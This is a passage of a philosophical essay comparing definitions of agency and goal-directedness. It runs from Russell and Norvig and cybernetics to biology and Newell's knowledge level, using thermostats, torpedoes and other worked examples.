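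4. An agent has to adapt its outputs to its inputs. The vacuum's simple policy does so by one standard, because the vacuum acts differently on clean and dirty squares. By another standard it is completely fixed, because the same percept always leads to the same action.

Once an observer has chosen a boundary, agency requires only the other three conditions. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on all four choices, which Abel and colleagues together call a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

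The argument gives good reason to think that any verdict on agency needs a frame, but some verdicts may still be the same in every reasonable frame. The claim about adaptivity, for instance, concerns "many" systems, not all. The broken thermostat produces the same output whatever its input, so it is hard to think of a natural standard by which it adapts. If there is none, it lacks agency in every reasonable frame, whatever goals an observer attributes to it.

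A quantity can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both speeds are objective, and anyone can convert one into the other. We can do something similar with the vacuum's boundary. If we know that the sensor misses dirt one time in ten, we can calculate the machine's policy from the software's.

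No comparable rule converts between different standards for what counts as a meaningful goal, so two observers who disagree about whether the broken thermostat has one can't settle the matter by calculation. They need a reason to prefer one standard. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose, but suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might be a basis. Practical purposes do favour some boundaries over others. A programmer looking for a bug will want to draw the line around the software, while a customer comparing two vacuums will want to draw it around the machine. The dependence on a frame is therefore a reason to state the frame, and it makes agency arbitrary only when nobody can give a reason for choosing one frame over another.

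### Agents that draw their own boundary

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, rather than have an observer draw its boundary. A living cell distinguishes itself by continually producing and repairing the membrane that encloses it. By contrast, an office worker can decide that a desk, a computer and a lamp form one system called a workplace, but nothing about those objects makes them a unit. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer would be another agent, whose boundary would depend on a further observer, and so on without end.

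Abel and colleagues took their four conditions largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, but they weakened the one about boundaries. They require only that a system have a boundary, while the original requires the system to make that boundary itself. The examples of the stick and the robot's software therefore don't refute the original condition. On the other hand, the regress is less serious than it looks, because an observer can apply a rule for drawing boundaries without first proving that they are an agent.

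Barandiaran and colleagues call this condition individuality and add two more. "Interactional asymmetry" means the system actively influences its exchanges with its environment, at least some of the time. They don't require an agent to supply the energy for its actions, because a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind but controls its flight with small movements. They also don't rely on statistical measures of whether the system influences the environment or the reverse, because for most of the way down, a person diving into the sea is physically very similar to a person falling off a cliff. The difference is that the diver started the fall, through muscle movements that changed how the body and its surroundings would interact.

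The definition's last condition, "normativity", requires the system to regulate its exchanges with its environment by a norm or goal that it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, so those laws aren't a norm for it. The norm must also come from the system itself. In the simplest organisms, it comes from the need to stay alive.

Barandiaran and colleagues test their conditions on several cases. A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors don't follow any of the person's norms. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions, but robots normally don't. They think people call a robot an agent because its parts hold together mechanically and it performs well by a standard that a designer or observer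 finds useful. Russell and Norvig's performance measure is such a standard, so a system can be a good example of an agent in their textbook without counting as one under this definition.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) develops a related biological theory in which being goal-directed is not enough to make a system an agent. A system is goal-directed if it tends to maintain what keeps it viable. To be an agent, it must also anticipate what is coming and adjust its relations with its environment accordingly.

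### A coffee cup with a goal

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an object as a set of attributes together with a set of actions it can perform, and an agent as an object with at least one goal. The goal can belong to somebody else. Holding liquid counts as one of a cup's actions, so a cup becomes a person's agent when that person uses it to store coffee. If it stands on a table and serves nobody's purpose, it is only an object. An observer may not be able to tell which it is, as when a waiter finds a half-full cup of tea and has to decide whether the customer still wants it.

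The definition can count a cup as an agent, odd as that sounds, because one ordinary meaning of "agent" is someone or something that acts for another. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one. A robot's goal may likewise be implicit in the design of its hardware or software.

Their definition and Russell and Norvig's each include things the other excludes. The cup is an agent under their definition because it has a goal, but it fails the textbook's because it has no sensors. A robot that has working sensors and motors but no goal, and so moves at random, is an agent only under the textbook's definition.

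If agents can borrow their goals from other agents, some agent must have goals it didn't borrow. Luck and d'Inverno therefore add a further class, autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. Greed, for example, might lead to the goal of robbing a bank. The cup can never belong to this class, but a robot might if it could stop fitting tyres and set itself the goal of recharging when its power ran low.

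Even what Wooldridge and Jennings call the weak notion of agency requires more than a goal. An agent must operate without direct intervention from humans or others, communicate with other agents, respond in good time to changes in its environment, and take the initiative in pursuit of goals. A thermostat responds to changes, but it doesn't communicate in their sense or take the initiative. Their stronger notion adds concepts that people usually apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

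### Definitions for AI agents

Recent proposals mostly respond to systems built on language models. Bent requires, at minimum, that an agent have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and acting in several steps, and keep a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Russell and Norvig's reflex vacuum fails the last two requirements because it does not plan and has no memory. Bent presents the proposal as building on Russell and Norvig, but treats their remark about creating and pursuing goals as part of their definition, so the proposal departs from that definition more than it appears to.

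In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents, which pursue goals, from processes, which execute programs. Foster's agents also persist over time, decide when to act and work in environments that nobody could fully describe in advance. Some older software arguably has these properties too. A Kubernetes operator, for example, monitors a cluster of computers and corrects any departure from the state its users want. Foster replies that a developer wrote the operator's responses beforehand, whereas an agent based on a language model can work out a new course of action after someone gives it a goal.

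Foster describes this as the difference between executing a policy and generating one, which doesn't fit Russell and Norvig's use of "policy". For them, a policy covers every possible percept sequence, including those that contain a new request from a user. A language model with fixed parameters already has such a policy, although nobody could write it out. Foster notes that the model is a fixed function when it runs. So the difference he has in mind is in the agent program, and in how much of the behaviour its designers had to work out themselves.

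Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have perception, intent, constraints, feedback and a way to weigh what matters in the present situation. A system that lacks any of these isn't an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira also argues that memory, tools and a planner aren't enough, because a system can have all three and still be unable to judge when to act. His example is a personal assistant that detects a warning from work, messages about a school event and a reminder that its user hasn't moved for hours. If it interrupts the user three times, it has failed even though it perceived everything correctly.

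Some definitions of artificial agents don't require goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes one by the philosophers Floridi and Sanders (2004), which requires interaction with an environment, autonomy and the ability to learn from past interactions. Wissuchek and Zschech think the omission of goals matters because people usually design artificial systems for specific objectives. They combine this definition with the conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues to include goals. But they drop the requirement that the system produce its own boundary, and they accept goals that come from users.

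Standards bodies and governments usually include goals as well. oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, a technical specification, cites a 2022 international standard under which an AI agent senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This is close to Russell and Norvig's definition with a goal added. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, a summary of a February 2026 working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes AI agents as partly autonomous systems that sense and affect their surroundings, using tools where necessary, to reach specific goals. In August 2026, *Agentic AI* from CNIL, the French data protection authority, still found no universally accepted definition.

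The OECD also has an older and broader definition, which covers AI systems. *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, PPC Land's trade-press report on the working paper, quotes it. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, which can influence a physical or virtual environment. This has the same structure as the textbook's account, with input in place of percepts and outputs in place of actions. PPC Land counts Russell and Norvig's work as part of the academic canon behind the working paper and lists Russell among the contributors. The definition could plausibly derive from the textbook, but these links are to the 2026 paper, not the older definition, and almost any account of a control system would include input, output and an environment.

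The definition differs from the textbook's in two ways. It requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs, which probably excludes a payroll program that applies fixed formulas. It also requires the system to do this "for explicit or implicit objectives". An objective is therefore part of the definition, but nobody has to have stated it and the system doesn't have to store it. Russell and Norvig's 1995 footnote similarly allowed for goals that an agent doesn't represent. But without some limit on what counts as an implicit objective, the phrase excludes very little, since even the broken thermostat could have the implicit objective of setting the room to 20 degrees.

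### What the goals exclude

A working thermostat is a useful test of what each definition adds.

| Definition | Does an agent need a goal? | What else does it need? | Is a thermostat an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | No | Sensors and effectors | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, possibly a designer's | Actions that affect later sensing, continuity over time | Yes |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Yes, possibly a user's | Nothing, not even sensors | Yes, while it serves a purpose |
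| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Yes | Initiative, communication, autonomy, timely responses | No |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Yes, its own | A boundary that it produces, active influence on its exchanges | No |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Interaction, autonomy, learning | No, unless it learns |
| Bent | Yes | Planning, memory, a lasting effect | No |
| Foster | Yes | Persistence, autonomy, an open environment, new courses of action | No |
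| Ferreira | Yes, as intent | Perception, constraints, feedback, a sense of what matters | No |

Most of these definitions also require goals, but none excludes the thermostat just for lacking a goal. Those that exclude it do so because it doesn't plan, learn, communicate or take the initiative, or because someone else chose its target temperature. The goal requirement is very easy to meet if a user or designer can supply the goal, as the coffee cup shows. It becomes demanding only when a definition also specifies where the goal must come from or what the system must do with it.

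The newer definitions also emphasize goals over perception, whereas the textbook does the reverse. PPC Land reports that all 18 sources reviewed in the OECD's working paper mention objectives, but only four mention data or input. The other 14 probably leave out input because an AI agent obviously needs it for a task such as booking a flight. Russell and Norvig may have left out goals because a thing can sense and act without anyone having decided what it is trying to achieve.

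## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Almost anything can have a goal if a designer, a user or an observer can simply supply one. On a more demanding view, goal-directed behaviour differs from other behaviour in a way that an observer could recognise without knowing who built the system or what is inside it. The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow tried to define this difference in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

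"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes an object by its output, which is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, which is any outside event that modifies it. The paper deliberately leaves out the object's internal structure. Half a century later, Russell and Norvig used much the same idea when they described agents in terms of percepts and actions.

### A clock, a gun and a torpedo

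The essay first separates active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For a torpedo, that could be contact with a ship.

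Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. But they think purpose is more than a matter of interpretation, because people know it from their own voluntary actions. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects that purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reject the view that all machines are purposeful. Designers make roulette wheels to produce random results. A clock serves its owner's purpose and moves in an orderly way, but its hands aren't moving toward a final condition. A person can use a gun to hit a target but can also fire it at random, so the goal isn't part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because it turns when the ship turns. They call it "intrinsically purposeful", meaning only that pursuit of the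 target is built into how it operates. They don't claim that the torpedo cares about the ship.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. The difference between where it is heading and where the target is, called the error, controls its steering at each moment, and the steering reduces the error. The essay reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. Many scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future event, such as the collision, to cause an earlier one, such as the turn. With feedback, the present error causes the turn, so no future event has to cause it.

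The essay isn't entirely consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It suggests that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback, then describes some that doesn't use it. One example is a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for signals from its eyes to correct the movement. Presumably the snake needs signals from the frog before the strike but not during it. The other example is a machine that someone has set to hit a light although it can't detect light. That machine never receives a signal from its goal, and it is hard to see how it differs from the gun.

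### A thermostat in cold weather

The feedback idea is easiest to check on a thermostat, a much older device than the torpedo. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the scholar Peiresc, who wrote in 1624 about a furnace that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel claimed would keep a fire at any chosen temperature.

Suppose a room loses 1 degree every ten minutes for each 10 degrees it is warmer than the air outdoors. Its heater adds 3 degrees every ten minutes while it is on. A thermostat switches the heater on when the room is below 20 degrees and off when it is above. An identical room next door has the same kind of heater, but a timer runs it one-third of the time, whatever the temperature.

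| Outdoors | Share of the time the thermostat runs the heater | Room with the thermostat | Room with the timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | one-third | about 20 | about 20 |
| 0 degrees | two-thirds | about 20 | about 10 |
| −10 degrees | all of it | about 20 | about 0 |
| −15 degrees | all of it | about 15 | about −5 |

An observer could not tell from the temperatures which room has the thermostat when it is 10 degrees outdoors, but could easily tell when it is freezing. The thermostat has no information about the weather. It responds only to whether the room is above or below 20 degrees, so it would respond in the same way to an open window or a room full of guests.

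In the last row, the room stays 5 degrees short of the target because the heater is too weak. But the thermostat keeps the heater on continuously, which is still what we would expect of something trying to reach 20 degrees.

*Foundations of human spatial problem solving* distinguishes two kinds of error. An error against a rule is a failure to produce the action the rule specifies, and an error against a goal is a failure to produce the desired final state. When the timer's room falls to 10 degrees, the timer has made no error against its rule, because it ran the heater for exactly one-third of the time. The thermostat also follows a rule, and in the last row it follows that rule perfectly while missing the goal. Its rule is special because following it normally reduces the error against the goal.

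Feedback doesn't guarantee success even when the machine is powerful enough. Suppose a machine steering toward a light is 4 degrees off course to the right. If each correction is half the error, the error shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 6 degrees left, then 9 right, then 13.5 left, and misses the light.

Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similarity between a machine's behaviour and that of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest, but when one of them lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The comparison led Rosenblueth and colleagues to hypothesise that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The patients also show that behaviour can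 have a goal even while moving further and further from it.

Some systems also predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

### The car that follows a man

The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the essay's definitions. The essay defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. It also uses the word "correlation" once without defining it. Taylor notes that in ordinary usage, calling two things correlated means only that they stand in some mutual relationship.

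The complaint about "correlation" is serious because, if any relationship will do, every process that ends has a final condition that could be its goal. A boulder that rolls down a hill, for example, finishes in a definite spatial relationship to a tree at the bottom. Somebody has to decide which final condition is the goal, and Taylor suspected that nobody could do this for an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that a torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and not to end up in pieces on the seabed, partly because we know that navies buy torpedoes to sink ships.

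Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there was little in the original paper to which he did not "emphatically object". In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

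If a man being chased by a car runs left, he should expect the car to turn left whether a person or a machine is steering. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks goals are irrelevant to the behaviour of machines, but it doesn't address Taylor's worry about how to identify the goal. A car whose goal is to hit the man and a car whose goal is to stay close behind him could behave identically until he stopped. We could at least ask a human driver which goal he had. Taylor went on to explain purposes by desires and beliefs, which the behavioural method leaves out.

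### Searching for something that isn't there

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler set out two difficulties for the feedback account that later writers have kept returning to.

One problem for accounts that define purpose by signals from the goal is that they can't explain behaviour whose goal-object is missing. Suppose a woman searches her kitchen for keys she has left at work. Her search is plainly purposeful, but there are no keys in the kitchen to send her signals, and the search will never end in a definite relationship between her and the keys. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming toward the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up.

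A natural repair is to say what would happen if things were different. If the keys were in the kitchen, the woman would find them and stop. This works for keys and streams, but it is less convincing for an inventor who spends years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine, because the laws of physics rule out success in any situation. The repair also needs a limit on which differences count. A boulder would reach the top of the hill if a strong enough wind pushed it, but nobody thinks the top is its goal.

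Scheffler's other difficulty is multiple goals. When a cat waits at a mousehole and catches a mouse, it has the mouse, it has a meal, and the house has one mouse fewer. The difficulty is identifying which of these final conditions was the goal.

Disturbing a system can rule out some candidates for its goal. Our thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees and also keeps the liquid in a thermometer on the table at a certain height. If somebody puts the thermometer in the fridge, the liquid falls and the thermostat does nothing, so the height of the liquid wasn't the goal. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some plankton move up and down in the water during the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton respond to light, but constant light is probably not what benefits them. Okasha thinks the benefit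 is more likely something that accompanies constant light, such as avoiding predators.

The same method gives an awkward result for the thermostat. If somebody puts a hot lamp next to it, the thermostat switches the heater off and the room gets cold. Judging by what it corrects, the thermostat keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees, and the room stays at 20 only when the sensor and the room are at the same temperature.

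### The ball in the bowl

Other philosophers tried to improve the account while keeping its basic approach. According to Okasha, Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1977 both held that the way a system's parts are organised makes it goal-directed, whether the system is a person, a plant or a machine. Their account has three requirements.

*Persistence* means that the system keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. *Plasticity* means that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. The third requirement, *orthogonality*, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure", means roughly that whatever makes the correction must be able to vary independently of what it corrects.

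Biologists had already collected many examples of the first two. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (Russell, 2018) is a chapter from a 1945 book by the marine biologist E. S. Russell, who has no connection with the AI textbook. A salmon that meets a waterfall leaps at it repeatedly until it gets over or falls back exhausted. When a wound heals, the tissue underneath contracts and new skin cells spread over the surface. If an experimenter prevents either process, the other speeds up and the wound still closes in the normal time.

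*Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube, has several responses to a stream of irritating particles. First it bends away. If that doesn't help, it briefly reverses the beating of the tiny hairs that draw in water. Then it contracts into its tube, repeatedly and for longer each time. Finally, it breaks loose and swims off to make a new tube.

The AI textbook's dung beetle doesn't notice when its ball is missing. Yet Russell reports that a beetle without its hind legs will push the ball with its middle legs and the stumps, and that one that has also lost its middle legs will still try to use the end of its abdomen. So the same animal can be very flexible in how it moves the ball and still not adjust at all when the ball is missing.

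Russell adds that goal-directed activity stops when the goal is reached, even if something other than the animal brings it about. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red cells until the number is back to normal, but it makes no extra cells if an experimenter quickly replaces the blood by transfusion. The thermostat meets this criterion too, since it leaves the heater off when sunshine warms the room.

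*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* uses the term "equifinality" for reaching the same result from different starting conditions, and contrasts goal-directed systems with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it. Unlike the leaf, a ball in a bowl has equifinality, since it rolls to the bottom wherever it is released and returns there if nudged. So does a pendulum, which friction eventually brings to rest at its lowest point. But almost nobody would say that either has a goal, which is why the ball is the standard counterexample to the idea that equifinality is enough to make behaviour goal-directed.

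The independence requirement is meant to exclude systems such as a pendulum or a ball in a bowl. The force that pulls a pendulum back along its arc equals its weight times the sine of its angle from the vertical, so it is about 0.17 of the weight at 10 degrees and about 0.34 at 20 degrees. Because the angle at any instant determines the force at that instant, the correction can't vary independently of the displacement. The slope of the bowl determines the force on the ball in the same way.

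In the thermostat example, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature. The room may be at 18 degrees with the heater still off for a moment after someone opens a window, and someone could run the heater by hand in a room at 25. The heater's state normally corresponds to the temperature only because a separate mechanism connects them.

This test has at least two problems. First, while the wiring is intact, it fixes what the heater will do about as firmly as the bowl fixes what the ball will do. Someone who defends the test by imagining different wiring has to explain why we can't also imagine a different bowl. Second, the result depends on the choice of variables. A pendulum at 10 degrees could be moving at many different speeds, so its angle and speed are independent. The defender can say that the speed isn't what corrects the angle, but then we need to know what counts as a correction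 before we can apply the test.

I think the requirement still points to a real difference, which shows up when something breaks. If someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the heater still works but the correction stops. The ball, the bowl and gravity have no comparable part to disconnect. But that difference is about what is inside the system, and the original aim was to do without such information.

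Rosenblueth and colleagues had another way to exclude the ball. In their scheme, only active behaviour can be purposeful, and the ball's behaviour is passive because its energy came from the hand that lifted it. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a soaring bird may well be looking for food. A thermostat would be passive too, since it controls energy that comes from elsewhere, unless we count the heater as part of the system.

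Humans can have goals without showing much persistence or plasticity. Okasha points out that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and that when an action fails they sometimes try another way and sometimes give up. Judged by persistence alone, a thermostat would be more goal-directed than a student who abandons an essay after an hour, though the student certainly had a goal. Persistence and plasticity are therefore better as measures of how reliably a system reaches a certain result than as conditions for having a goal.

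### Blood clots and full stomachs

Recent work in biology has tried to describe goal-directed activity more exactly before explaining it. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, complain that many accounts mix description with explanation. The biologist Ernst Mayr, for instance, defined goal-directed processes partly by the genetic programme that guides them. But some birds inherit their songs and others learn them. Researchers have to find out which by studying the birds, so the answer shouldn't be built into the definition.

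Hill and colleagues propose that goal-directed activities are alike in that they can go well or badly. A blood clot, for example, has to form when there is an injury and only then. It can form too late, grow too large or appear in the wrong place, and any of these can kill.

They also examine what starts and stops the activity. The goal of clotting is to prevent a dangerous loss of blood, but the blood detects injuries only indirectly. Damage to a vessel exposes collagen, a large protein in its wall. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, have receptors for a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along the collagen. Clotting begins when those receptors bind to the sequence. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a "marker", meaning something that reliably accompanies the injury and can stand in for it.

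Eating stops in a similar way. An animal stops when its stomach stretches and certain hormones rise, which are signs that enough food is on the way to its tissues. The goal of eating is to supply those tissues with nutrients, but this can take several hours, and an animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much.

Markers explain fairly well how behaviour can be goal-directed when the goal-object is missing. The signals that guide the behaviour need only come from something that usually accompanies the goal, so the behaviour can begin and continue when the goal isn't there. This also explains why some behaviour is misdirected. The same amino-acid sequence can be exposed on a fatty deposit in an artery, where there is no injury, and the resulting clot can block the artery. Flies go to the Venus flytrap because it gives off an odour like that of food.

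It is hard to say why these are mistakes. When a person's immune system attacks their own cells, an observer could conclude that its goal is to destroy those cells. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised this objection to Nagel. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy an infection, but the immune system can't distinguish the markers on those cells from those of an infection. This description is surely right, but it relies on knowing that fighting infection helps to keep the person alive, which nobody could learn just by watching what the immune cells correct.

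Some standards are less directly tied to survival. A young male zebra finch learns a song by imitating his father, and practises it thousands of times. Brain recordings show that certain neurons, which also respond to rewards such as food, are more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's song. The bird can therefore improve his song before it has attracted a mate.

Okasha doubts that all these cases belong together. How a tadpole becomes a frog, how a salamander regrows a limb and how a salmon finds its stream have quite different explanations, and understanding one does not help us understand the others. Perhaps we group them only because each reminds us of a person pursuing an aim. Experiments suggest that people see purpose too readily from an early age, and philosophers and biologists may do the same. Okasha thinks goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world only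 if the cases share something in their internal mechanisms.

Hill and colleagues would reject that condition, since they take the shared feature to be the possibility of error. The disagreement depends partly on what one wants to use the category for. A category may help predict that a salmon will try another channel if the first is blocked, even if it doesn't help predict how the salmon navigates.

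### Serving a purpose and having one

The thermostat next to the lamp also has a marker, the temperature at one point on the wall, which usually corresponds to the temperature of the room. When the lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold, which is a failure for the people in the room but not for the thermostat.

In 1953, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued against cybernetics that a target-seeking torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one of its own. It carries out the navy's purpose of sinking a ship, as a hammer carries out a carpenter's, though with more machinery. An animal, by contrast, looks for food because it needs food to go on existing. An account of feedback may describe how the animal gets to the food, but Jonas thought it leaves out this need, which purpose requires.

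*A Matter of Time* similarly distinguishes assigned purpose from internal purpose. A thermostat's purpose is assigned by a user or designer, whereas an organism's parts help keep the whole going, which in turn allows the parts to keep working. Persistence alone doesn't distinguish the two, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The paper adds that internal purpose doesn't by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

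Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain how self-maintenance could produce a standard of success. The rest of the body depends on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on the rest of the body. If the heart pumps too slowly, it fails by a standard that comes from the body's own organisation. This standard doesn't depend on an observer or on the history of the species.

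They extend the idea from organs to habits. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next more likely. A single habit depends on a host and is not much like an agent itself. But a web of habits that support and limit each other can have conditions for its own survival, and an action can succeed or fail depending on whether it fits with the rest of the web. The self-maintenance view has trouble explaining why people pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, and some that harm it. Habits help here because a habit such as smoking can sustain itself while damaging the body.

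For behaviour to have a goal in this sense, Barandiaran and Rama require that

- the system starts the action in relation to the goal;
- it adjusts to disturbances or tries another strategy as it goes along;
- it ends the action in a way that makes sense given the goal, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently.

The last requirement improves on simple persistence because it allows for the student who sensibly abandons an essay. Barandiaran and Rama's main example is also a case of searching in the wrong place. In the psychologist Jean Piaget's task, an infant finds a toy several times at place A, then watches someone hide it at place B, but still reaches for A. They argue that the infant's behaviour meets all three requirements, and that the error comes from poor coordination among the infant's goals and habits.

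The thermostat arguably meets the first two requirements and part of the third, since it starts the heater, compensates for the weather and stops at 20 degrees. It lacks the background, because its continued existence doesn't depend on whether the room is warm. Someone could build a thermostat that shuts down for good if the room freezes, but few people would say that it had a goal of its own. This suggests that the view needs the stronger idea of a system that produces and repairs its own parts, not just one that can be destroyed.

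In 1999 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a different dividing line, learning. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, so its shape indicates how warm the room is, and the bending switches the heater. But the strip controls the heater because an engineer connected them. Similarly, natural selection connected a plant's responses to the seasons. When an animal learns, its own experience makes the connection. An internal state comes to control the animal's movements because of what that state has indicated during its life. Dretske thought that only then does the behaviour have reasons that belong to the animal.

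Hill and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys sometimes happened to touch a lever after a light came on, and then received fruit juice. After many repetitions, they pressed the lever as soon as they saw the light. Neurons that had responded to the sight or touch of food now responded to the light as well. On Dretske's view, the monkeys' own history explains why the light makes them press.

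Hill and colleagues draw a different lesson from such cases. They argue that inherited and learned markers work in the same way, and that both can produce timely and effective action or mistakes. If so, goal-directed behaviour doesn't require learning. Dretske could accept this and say that he was asking which goals belong to the individual. But then the two accounts of where real goals come from, self-maintenance and learning, disagree about particular cases. A bacterium that swims toward food by an inherited mechanism maintains itself but may learn nothing. A taxi program that learns from its tips to drive more smoothly doesn't maintain itself, and its designers chose the standard it learns by.

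### Whether the origin matters

Defenders of the behavioural account can grant all of this and still deny that it affects explanation. For example, the captain of a ship with a torpedo behind it needs to know that the torpedo will turn if the ship turns, that it will keep turning, and that a noisy decoy might draw it away. "It is trying to hit us" covers all of these. The captain's predictions would be no better if the torpedo had evolved in the sea or had learned to chase ships by trial and error.

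The purpose somebody assigned to a machine can even lead us to predict its behaviour wrongly. Suppose a fault makes the torpedo home in on the ship that fired it. Its builders' purpose is still to sink the enemy, but anyone who used that purpose to predict its path would be wrong. Likewise, a thermostat with a badly printed dial may hold the room at 17 degrees when its owner has chosen 20. People use "goal" for at least two things here, the temperature the owner chose and the temperature the thermostat actually maintains, and only the second explains why the heater goes off at 17.

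Copies raise a further problem for views that rely on history. If an engineer copies everything a learning robot has acquired into a new robot, the two will behave identically from then on, although only the first has learned anything. Dretske's account would at first treat them differently, and it is hard to think of any observation that would justify this.

Some biologists also judge explanations that refer to goals by how useful they are. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) say that such explanations can be shorter and require less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. *Mind Everywhere* goes further and recommends applying concepts such as intelligence and cognition to groups of cells, on the grounds that this helps researchers learn to control how living tissue grows.

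None of this refutes Jonas, who asked whether anything matters to the torpedo. The captain doesn't need to answer that question, though someone who wondered whether it was wrong to destroy the torpedo would. The origin of a goal is also relevant to explanation when the goal might change. A thermostat holds the same temperature until someone turns the dial. A monkey that has learned to press a lever for juice can stop once the juice no longer comes. An inherited response to a marker may take many generations to disappear, even after it has become fatal.

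## How a goal explains behaviour without describing the mechanism

The captain who expects a torpedo to turn when the ship turns is assuming that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship, and also that it can detect the ship and turn.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and cheese at a hole on its right. Almost anyone would predict that the mouse will go right, and the prediction follows from four assumptions:

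1. The mouse wants to eat the cheese and to avoid the cat.
2. It can see where they both are.
3. It can run to either hole.
4. It is roughly rational, so it does what its information suggests will achieve its goals.

The prediction would not follow if the mouse were blind or deranged, or if someone had blocked the right-hand hole. The same assumptions explain the run afterwards. An observer who sees the mouse go right can look for a goal, and information the mouse could have had, that would make going right sensible. The same reasoning would apply to a robot mouse with a camera.

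### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the computer scientist Allen Newell turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of how to describe computers. Engineers can already describe the same machine at several levels, in terms of voltages, bits or the symbols in a program, and a programmer who works with symbols needn't know any electronics. Newell proposed another level directly above the program, at which the machine processes knowledge.

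He calls a system at this level an agent, in a narrower sense than Russell and Norvig's, because his agents always have goals. An agent consists of a body with which it can act, some knowledge and a set of goals. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: it selects any action that it knows will lead to one of its goals.

The principle doesn't describe how knowledge leads to action. Newell deliberately gave his agents so little internal structure that an observer doesn't need to know anything about it. He even defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent to predict its behaviour from the principle. Most of that knowledge is about the agent's surroundings, which the observer can usually see too. The observer can therefore imagine having the agent's goals and work out what to do.

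Physics has laws of a similar form. According to Fermat's principle of least time, which Newell mentions, light travelling between two points takes the quickest path. The principle predicts how much a beam bends on entering water, and is compatible with laws that describe the beam's progress from moment to moment.

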